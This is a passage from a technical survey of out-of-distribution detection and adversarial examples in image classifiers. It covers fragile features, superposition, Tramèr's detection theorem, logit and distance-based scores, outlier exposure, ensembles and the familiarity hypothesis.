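When the target was fixed, every altered dog might have the label "cat". A network that learned from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The trained network was instead right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in ordinary images.

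This account implies that the altered dog need not contain any rare feature. It has the visible features of a dog and the fragile features of a cat. Both are common in the training data, but their combination is unusual, as with the cow on the beach. Counting each feature separately would miss the combination, and so would counting pairs of features that people can name.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that works on ordinary images, so some attacks don't use fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that useful fragile features are enough to make a model vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't use such features "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The argument about an unfamiliar combination of useful features doesn't apply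 to these attacks.

Goh raised a different concern, that the small changes might also add a little of the target's visible features. He found that these added features could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets, but they can't easily explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong class.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should count as features. It argues that if they were as useful as an image's natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This standard is stricter than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who only require a feature to correlate with the label in one classification task.

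### Interference between stored features

The other account concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network stores more features than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Stevinson and colleagues express the consequence as follows. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and a direction **v**ᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

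*a*ⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *a*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Suppose 40 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An ordinary photograph activates three of them at a strength of 0.5, which adds 0.15 to the reading for "cat", an amount small enough for the network to learn to ignore. A photograph altered to activate all 40 at the same strength adds 2, which may be enough to change the answer.

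Such a photograph is out-of-distribution because of its combination of features. Stevinson and colleagues write that an attacker can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces". Superposition works well when few features are active at once, as is normal in training, but an attack activates many at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in very small networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without superposition.

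Gorton and Lewis extended the test with small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then restore them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Conversely, training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

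For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and couldn't think of another explanation. But Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts much the same result. A network that learns to ignore fragile features has fewer features to store, so becoming robust could reduce superposition even if superposition didn't cause the original weakness.

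Stevinson and colleagues made a more exact prediction by using the overlaps in a simplified network to calculate which small change would most effectively switch the network's output from one class to another. The changes found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted change, compared with about 0 for random changes. Attacks also transferred more often between networks that stored their features in similar arrangements, with success rising from 5% to 98%. The researchers report the predicted structure in image classifiers too, mainly ones with a narrow layer inserted to force superposition. They say superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

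Both accounts explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the networks learn the same fragile features, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that similar data produces similar overlaps. The transfer of attacks between networks therefore doesn't favour either account, and both could be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because attacks activate interfering mixtures of useful features.

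### Opponents who adapt

AUROC and FPR95 are averages over test inputs collected in advance. They don't measure how well a detector holds up against an opponent who sees how it behaves and chooses inputs accordingly. Even an opponent who only guesses can succeed by trying many times. If a detector misses 1% of altered images and each attempt is independent, an opponent who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

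Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many published detectors of adversarial examples failed completely when researchers later tested them against attacks designed to evade them. He also gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures.

Detecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to refuse. Tramèr proves that the two are nearly equivalent. He considers a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every image within ε of *x*, either gives the right answer or rejects it. From this he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

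1. Take an altered image *x*′ that lies within ε/2 of the original *x*. If the detector accepts *x*′, return its answer.
2. If the detector rejects *x*′, search all the images within ε/2 of *x*′ for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts *x*, which lies within ε/2 of *x*′. Any image the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*, so an accepted answer for that image must be correct.

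The proof follows the logic of error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three changes. The receiver can correct one wrong digit by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to use with a neural network, but the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9. If so, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Most of the papers reported tests only against fixed attacks. For another detector, the changes allowed on handwritten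 digits were larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

The claims could still be true despite the theorem if a very slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because existing evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit his result closely. On CIFAR-10, a detector with such a guarantee reached 37% at ε = 8/255, and a classifier with one reached 39% at half that distance.

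The theorem covers only changes that can be measured as a distance from a correctly classified original. It doesn't imply that an aeroplane is hard to detect among cats and dogs, because the aeroplane is not a slightly altered cat or dog. It also doesn't cover an attacker who picks an unaltered photograph that the classifier already gets wrong. A developer who expects out-of-distribution inputs to arise only by accident can therefore rely on average detection rates measured on similar inputs, but one who expects attacks needs a bound on the worst case, or at least tests by people who know the detector and try to defeat it.

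## Scoring inputs with a trained classifier

The detectors that need the least extra computation score an input using the embedding and logits that the classifier already computes for it. Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. In the formulas below, *h* is the embedding of the input *x* and *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*.

### Scores from the logits

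The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the classifier picks:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a classifier's top probability tends to be lower for misclassified and OOD inputs than for inputs it classifies correctly. The detector stores only a threshold from training. The probabilities are misleading if taken literally. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it usually gave real digits higher probabilities, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. On CIFAR-10, the score also separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, which makes it a natural choice when the aim is to prevent mistakes.

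The score works less well with many similar classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives ten breeds of dog a logit of 12 each and every other class a logit of 0. The top probability is only 10%, although the image clearly shows a dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore use the largest logit itself:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *z*ₖ

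The largest logit stays at 12 however many breeds have that logit. For a classifier trained on Places365, a large collection of scenes, switching to the largest logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look quite different, it made almost no difference (90.1% and 90.2%). The largest logit also suits classifiers that can give a photograph several labels, such as "cow" and "grass", because their class probabilities need not add up to one.

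The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

and use −*E*(*x*) as the score. The temperature *T* is a positive constant, normally 1. At *T* = 1, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, the energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. As *T* approaches 0, the score approaches the largest logit. The scores compare as follows:

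| Logits | Top softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy score (*T* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 10 | 10.02 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 5 | 6.10 |

The second row adds 5 to every logit of the first. The softmax probability stays the same, because its logarithm is the largest logit minus the energy score and both rise by 5. The logits (5, 5, 5) show how the energy score differs from the largest logit. For the same largest logit, an input that fits several classes equally well gets a higher energy score than one that fits a single class, by up to log *K* when there are *K* classes.

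Liu and colleagues compared top probability with an energy score on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, using energy instead of top probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

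Both the largest logit and the energy score rely on familiar inputs producing larger logits overall. Liu and colleagues argue that training causes this by raising the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't directly favor larger logits overall. A better reason to expect larger logits on familiar inputs is that, as Kang and colleagues found, activations tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs.

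### Mahalanobis distance

An embedding can be unusual even when its logits are not. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its distance from the nearest class in the embedding:

1. Average the training embeddings of each class *k* to get the class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from each training embedding *h*ᵢ the mean of its own class, μ₍ᵢ₎, and compute one covariance matrix *V* from all *N* differences.
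3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean and take the negative of the smallest.

*V* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)(*h*ᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)ᵀ

*d*ₖ(*h*) = (*h* − μₖ)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*h* − μₖ)

*s*(*x*) = −minₖ *d*ₖ(*h*)

The matrix *V* describes the typical spread within a class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from the covariance of the whole training set, which also includes the distances between classes. All classes share one matrix partly because estimating a separate one for each class takes more data. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that the estimate for a class fails when the class has fewer examples than there are numbers in the embedding. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few for an embedding of 512 numbers, but a shared matrix can be estimated from all 50,000 images.

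Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, which vary independently within each class. Dogs have the mean (0, 0) and cats the mean (12, 0), and the training set contains equally many of each. Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. Two new inputs then compare as follows:

| Input | Euclidean distance from the dog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
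|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 4 | 4²/3² = 1.78 |
| B, at (0, 2) | 2 | 2²/0.5² = 16 |

A looks stranger than B by Euclidean distance but less strange by Mahalanobis distance, because dogs often vary by 4 in the first number and almost never by 2 in the second.

The score assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds lead to class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. But a softmax classifier's classes need not form such clouds, since other distributions lead to the same form.

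They also add two refinements. One changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

*x̂* = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ *s*(*x*))

This pixel change can widen the gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs, but it slows the detector, which has to compute a gradient for every input. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* had earlier used the same method with the softmax probability. The other refinement computes the score at several layers and adds the results with learned weights. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as OOD, the two refinements together cut the FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%.

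### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Directions that have nothing to do with the classes can dominate the Mahalanobis distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance, *d*₀, which they compute from the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings without regard to class:

*s*(*x*) = −minₖ [*d*ₖ(*h*) − *d*₀(*h*)]

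In the two-dimensional example, the overall mean is (6, 0). The overall variance of the first number is 45, which is 9 within each class plus 36 between the classes. The variance of the second number remains 0.25. The relative distance for B is 16 − 16.8 = −0.8. A dog exactly at the dog mean also gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so the relative version ignores the second number completely. The relative distance for A is 1.78 − 0.09 = 1.69, so A again looks stranger than B.

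This helps if the second number is noise, but not if it responds to wings. Ren and colleagues tested the relative version with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the remaining directions added similar amounts to the distances of both kinds of image and obscured the difference. The relative version raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. Its advantage mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the in-distribution classes, perhaps because fine-tuning removes much of the irrelevant variation.

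Apart from constants, the relative distance is the logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian densities. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to using density alone does not apply to the ratio.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix in response to new inputs rather than keeping it fixed after training. On near-OOD tests with ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 68.8% to 79.8%.

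### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the embeddings within each class follow a Gaussian distribution and found that they did not. Their score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The detector divides each training embedding by its length and stores the results. It treats a new input in the same way and finds the distance to its *m*-th nearest training example:

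*u* = *h* / ‖*h*‖

*s*(*x*) = −‖*u* − *u*₍ₘ₎‖

With *m* = 1, one strange training example is enough to make similar inputs look familiar. Sun and colleagues used *m* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. At *m* = 50, the two hairless cats in the training set would not make a third look familiar.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score on the same network. The Mahalanobis score did better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). Distances also depend on how the network learned its embedding. When Sun and colleagues trained the network to place images of the same class close together, the nearest-neighbour score's average FPR95 fell to 11.1%.

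The nearest-neighbour detector needs a lot of storage. For a million training images and an embedding of 512 numbers at four bytes each, it keeps about 2 gigabytes, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs about 3 megabytes for 1,000 classes. Speed is less of a problem, because approximate search methods find neighbours within milliseconds.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the two kinds of distance. If *r* is the nearest-neighbour distance, *d* a Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean and *n* the number of features, their score is

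*s*(*x*) = −√*n* log *r* − *d*²/2 + constant

Before inverting the covariance matrix, they add 1 to each diagonal entry, so that directions with very little variance contribute less to the distance. In the two-dimensional example, this would reduce B's squared distance from the dog mean from 16 to 3.2, but A's only from 1.78 to 1.6.

The nearest-neighbour distance uses the normalised embedding, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer, which recovers some of the information about size that normalisation removes. The gain over other methods can be small. On near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 91.1%, compared with 90.6% for the next best method.

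### ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. If a network computes 10 logits from an embedding of 512 numbers, the embedding can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Distances in the embedding can detect these changes, but they don't use the weights that the classifier uses to separate its classes.

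*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses both sources by adding an artificial logit to the real ones. Let *W* and *b* be the weights and constants of the last layer, so that *z* = *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*.

1. Shift the embeddings so that the constants disappear, with *h*′ = *h* + (*W*ᵀ)⁺*b*, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.
2. Find the *D* directions that account for most of the shifted training embeddings (the leading eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*, where each row of *X* is one shifted embedding). Store the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix *R*.
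3. For a new input, measure how much of the embedding lies in the remaining directions. This length, ‖*R*ᵀ*h*′‖, is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get the virtual logit *z*₀. The constant is the average largest logit on training examples divided by their average residual, so that *z*₀ has the same scale as the real logits.
5. Include *z*₀ in the softmax and use its probability as the score:

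ViM(*x*) = exp(*z*₀) / (exp(*z*₀) + Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ))

A higher ViM score means a less familiar input. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as *z*₀ + *E*(*x*) at *T* = 1, so the method adds the residual to the energy.

For example, suppose the average largest logit is 8 and the average residual is 2, so α is 4. An input with logits (10, 6, 5) and a residual of 1 has a virtual logit of 4 and a ViM score of 0.2%. If its residual were 3, the virtual logit would be 12 and the score would be 88%, but the energy would be the same.

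The number of directions, *D*, is chosen by convention. *In or Out?* (2023) keeps 1,000 directions for embeddings of at least 2,048 numbers, 512 for those of at least 768, and half of the directions for smaller embeddings. Scoring a new input takes little more computation than producing the logits.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use the main directions differently. They discard what lies outside them and then compute any of the usual scores. If the columns of *P* are the main directions and μ is the mean training embedding, the filtered embedding is

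*ĥ* = *PP*ᵀ(*h* − μ) + μ

Filtering improved many scores on convolutional networks, an older design for images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer design, using separate directions for the predicted class helped more. Filtering removes the part of the embedding that ViM measures, so it can help a score only if that part is mostly noise for that score.

### Scoring images against class names

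CLIP can score an image without a classifier trained on the user's classes. It turns the image into a vector *v* and each class name into a vector *t*ₖ. A method called maximum concept matching, which *In or Out?* describes, applies softmax to the cosine similarities between them:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(cos(*v*, *t*ₖ)/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*v*, *t*ⱼ)/*T*)

Suppose the names are "cat" and "dog" and *T* is 1. A photograph with similarities of 0.20 and 0.30 gets a score of 0.525. One with similarities of 0.21 and 0.22 gets 0.502, so it counts as less familiar. The narrow range of scores does no harm, because the threshold only has to fall between the two. But a photograph with similarities of 0.05 and 0.15 also gets 0.525, because softmax ignores the overall level here too. Using the highest similarity without softmax would keep that information.

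The user can add a class by typing its name, and the detector needs no reference images. CLIP's image vectors also work with the distance scores if reference images are available. Ren and colleagues used the relative Mahalanobis distance on CLIP vectors, without fine-tuning, to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 89.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

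Developers who can retrain the classifier may show it examples from outside its classes. In outlier exposure, they train it to give such examples equal probabilities for all *K* classes. Li and colleagues write the loss as a sum of two averages, which in terms of probabilities is

*L* = mean over training data of [−log *p*(*y*|*x*)] + α · mean over outliers of [−(1/*K*) Σₖ log *p*(*k*|*x*′)]

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label *y*, and α sets the weight of the outliers *x*′. If the classifier of cats and dogs gives an image of an aeroplane a 98% probability of being a dog, the second term is about 2.0. The term falls to its minimum of 0.69 when cat and dog each get 50%. After training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

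Equal probabilities constrain only the differences between logits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with energy-based training, which separates the energies directly. Liu and colleagues choose a lower limit *m*_in and an upper limit *m*_out, and add this penalty to the usual loss:

mean over training data of max(0, *E*(*x*) − *m*_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, *m*_out − *E*(*x*′))²

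With limits of −23 for training images and −5 for outliers, a training image with energy −20 adds 9 to its average and an outlier with energy −11 adds 36. An input on the correct side of its limit adds nothing. Liu and colleagues took their outliers from a huge collection of small web pictures, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 33.0% for energy without outliers, 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy-based training. A collection that broad may well contain pictures similar to those in the tests, so a developer with narrower outliers should expect a smaller improvement. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on familiar classes in a new style.

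Another option is to add an "unknown" class and give the outliers that label. The classifier then has *K* + 1 logits, and the score is one minus the probability of "unknown". The aeroplane now has a correct label, and the network can lower its training loss by learning features such as wings. According to Li and colleagues, this method works only when the training outliers closely resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later.

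### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting values. The detector averages their probabilities and measures how uncertain the average is by its entropy, *H* = −Σₖ *p*(*k*) log₂ *p*(*k*). If *p*_θ is the prediction of a network with weights θ, this total splits into two parts:

*H*(mean of *p*_θ) = mean of *H*(*p*_θ) + *I*

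The mean entropy of the separate networks is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy or ambiguous labels. The remainder, *I*, is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and appears as disagreement between the networks. Two networks that tell dogs from cats could give these results:

| "Dog", network 1 | "Dog", network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
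| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Both networks might give 50% for a blurred photograph that could show either animal. Its total uncertainty can match that of a photograph on which the networks confidently disagree, but its epistemic uncertainty is lower. Using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score assumes that the networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that disagreement also shrinks as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible.

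Training and running five networks takes about five times as much compute as one. An approximation that takes less compute is to use a single network and treat only the weights of its last layer as uncertain.

### Which score to use

The level of access to the classifier often determines which score to use. If a commercial service returns only probabilities, the energy score can't be computed, because the overall level of the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities.

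| Score | What it requires | When it is a good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | Likely mistakes matter more than novelty |
| Largest logit or energy | Logits | The classifier has many similar classes |
| Mahalanobis | Embeddings and labelled training data | Storage is tight and the expected inputs are far-OOD |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Embeddings and labelled training data | The expected inputs are near-OOD and nobody has fine-tuned the network |
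| Nearest neighbours | Stored embeddings of the training data | Classes have irregular shapes, or labels are missing |
| ViM | Embeddings, training data and last-layer weights | Unfamiliar inputs may be of many kinds |
| CLIP with class names | The image-text model and a list of names | The list of classes changes often |
| Outlier exposure or "unknown" class | Retraining and suitable outliers | The developer knows what will arrive |
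| Ensemble | Several trained networks | Training data are scarce |

The best choice of score also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the best choice to neural collapse, in which embeddings late in training tend to gather tightly around evenly spaced class means and the classifier's weights point towards those means. They found that scores based on class means or on the boundaries between classes did better on networks with stronger collapse.

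One study used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without any OOD data for that network. The predictor was fitted on one network design and applied to another. On average, the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best available score by 55–80% less than any single fixed choice did. This comparison somewhat favors the shortlist, because adding more scores can't make its best member worse, and a user without OOD data still has to pick one.

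## Why classifier scores miss out-of-distribution inputs

Classifier scores use only the features that the classifier learned for separating its known classes. Li and colleagues argue that this makes them the wrong tool for OOD detection, whatever formula is used to compute them. Logit scores measure the classifier's uncertainty among the known labels, and distance scores measure how unusual the embedding is. Neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

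This difference causes both false alarms and missed detections. For an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog on the same sofa, the classifier splits its probability between the two labels, so a logit score may flag the photograph even if the training set contains many like it. If the classifier gives a photograph of an aeroplane a 98% probability of being a dog, the score fails to flag it as out-of-distribution.

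### New classes with familiar embeddings

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't have to learn features that tell a cat from a dog. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

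These networks were trained on two or three classes, which makes overlap likely. To measure overlap in larger networks, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from embeddings labelled as familiar or OOD. A real detector doesn't have these labels. The embeddings came from four networks trained on ImageNet, and the OOD images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000), iNaturalist (wild species) and Textures (patterned surfaces). On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from OOD ones.

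A detector trained without the OOD images is unlikely to do much better than the oracle, a classifier trained on them. But Li and colleagues' claim that the oracle's remaining error is irreducible for any method based on features is a little too strong. A curved boundary might separate embeddings that a linear one can't, and an earlier layer may contain information missing from the last one.

Distance scores also make errors that the oracle avoids, because they give weight to directions that don't help detect unusual inputs. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent directions, and an image is ordinary in all but one of them, where it lies five standard deviations from its class mean. That direction adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance instead of the average 1. Among ordinary images, the squared distance averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39, so the extra 24 is within normal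 variation. If the detector used only 32 directions, including the unusual one, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 8, and the same image would score about three standard deviations above average.

To estimate how much this matters, Li and colleagues computed the main directions from familiar and OOD images together and kept the number of directions that gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

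However, which directions are useful depends on the out-of-distribution inputs. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to separate useful directions from useless ones, but they use only in-distribution data to do so. On the vision transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes did worse.

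### Familiar images with uncertain labels

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but each has only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images. Five networks made much less certain predictions on them than on other ImageNet images, and logit scores separated the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

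Picking the hardest familiar images lowers any detector's AUROC, but these images are hard for a reason unrelated to unfamiliarity. In principle, the energy score should handle them better than the maximum softmax probability, because several large logits raise it. Yet the researchers found higher uncertainty for them across a variety of scores.

The opposite error, accepting OOD inputs as familiar, is also common. Every logit score tested did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class of Textures, to which the networks often gave a confident label. Stripes may be a strong cue for known classes such as zebras. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images (its FPR95) across 14 networks and the three OOD collections. The averages for the largest logit, the energy score and entropy were also above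 60%.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it on SNLI, a dataset whose sentences come from image captions. All four logit scores had an FPR95 of at least 95%, which is no better than guessing. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a user might want the model to accept these sentences.

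### The familiarity hypothesis

Logit scores detect some OOD images even though classifiers don't learn the features of new classes. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that they do this mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so a new object can lower it in two ways. It can fail to activate features with positive weights, such as fur for "dog", or it can contain something that activates features with negative weights, which count against the class.

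To tell these apart, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes of object, including dogs, birds and trains. They identified the features that respond to the object rather than the background by blurring the main object in each photograph and recording which features became weaker. They then examined 857 images from seven new classes. In the image with the lowest top logit, object features with positive weights were weaker than usual, which lowered the logit by 6.2. Object features with negative weights lowered it by only 0.1. Across all 857 images, the positively weighted object features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

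A simpler measure, the number of features activated above a level of 1, gives the same result. In a network trained on six classes from CIFAR-10, images of those classes activated about ten features above this level, and images of the other four classes activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment on kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. When the experimenters shook a rod, a kitten played with it if its orientation matched the lines the kitten had seen, and ignored it otherwise.

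The hypothesis predicts that a detector will wrongly accept a photograph of a dog next to an animal that is absent from the training data. The dog activates all the usual dog features, so the logit for "dog" is high however strange the other animal is. Dietterich and Guyer argue for this prediction but don't test it. As a remedy, they suggest locating the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately, which works only if the program that locates objects also finds unfamiliar ones.

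If familiar features matter most, hiding a known object should make it look new. In one test, blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. Learning more features should also improve detection. In a test with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, also training on the other 80 classes raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the ten known classes.

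The remaining prediction was that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features that matter for its class. The AUROCs were:

| Known and new classes | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six known and four new | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ten known and ten new | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easier new ones | 81.8% | 63.5% |
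| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 harder new ones | 73.2% | 51.5% |

In all four tests, the new images come from the same kind of collection as the known ones. The prediction often fails when the new images come from a different kind. For example, in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance detected images of house numbers well. An image from a very different source may change the embedding in directions that don't affect any logit.

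Later work mostly accepts the hypothesis, though some of the evidence for it is weak. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that cropped images were easier to tell from CIFAR-10 than resized ones, and attributes this to cropping destroying familiar structure. But cropping also creates unfamiliar structure, so the result doesn't show which change the detector responded to. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses "familiarity trap" to describe how classifiers tend to mistake new classes for very similar known ones with high confidence.

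Two papers propose scores that also respond to new features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats whatever the learned features don't explain in an input as a sign of novelty, and reports fewer missed anomalies. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues argue that some information about new objects does reach the embedding, but that small weights then suppress it. For example, if one number in the embedding represents wings and its weights for "cat" and "dog" are both close to zero, wings have almost no effect on any score computed from the logits. Their method combines the embedding before and after multiplication by the weights, and they report that both parts contribute to better detection.

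### Backgrounds that usually come with a class

A classifier can also miss a new object when the background is familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the features of an image into invariant features, which determine the class, and environmental features, which tend to occur with it. For a waterbird, the beak and claws are invariant and the water behind it is environmental. They call an image spurious OOD if it has familiar environmental features but no invariant features of any known class. A Photograph of a boat on water is an example. An indoor photograph of a cat has neither kind of feature, so it is non-spurious OOD.

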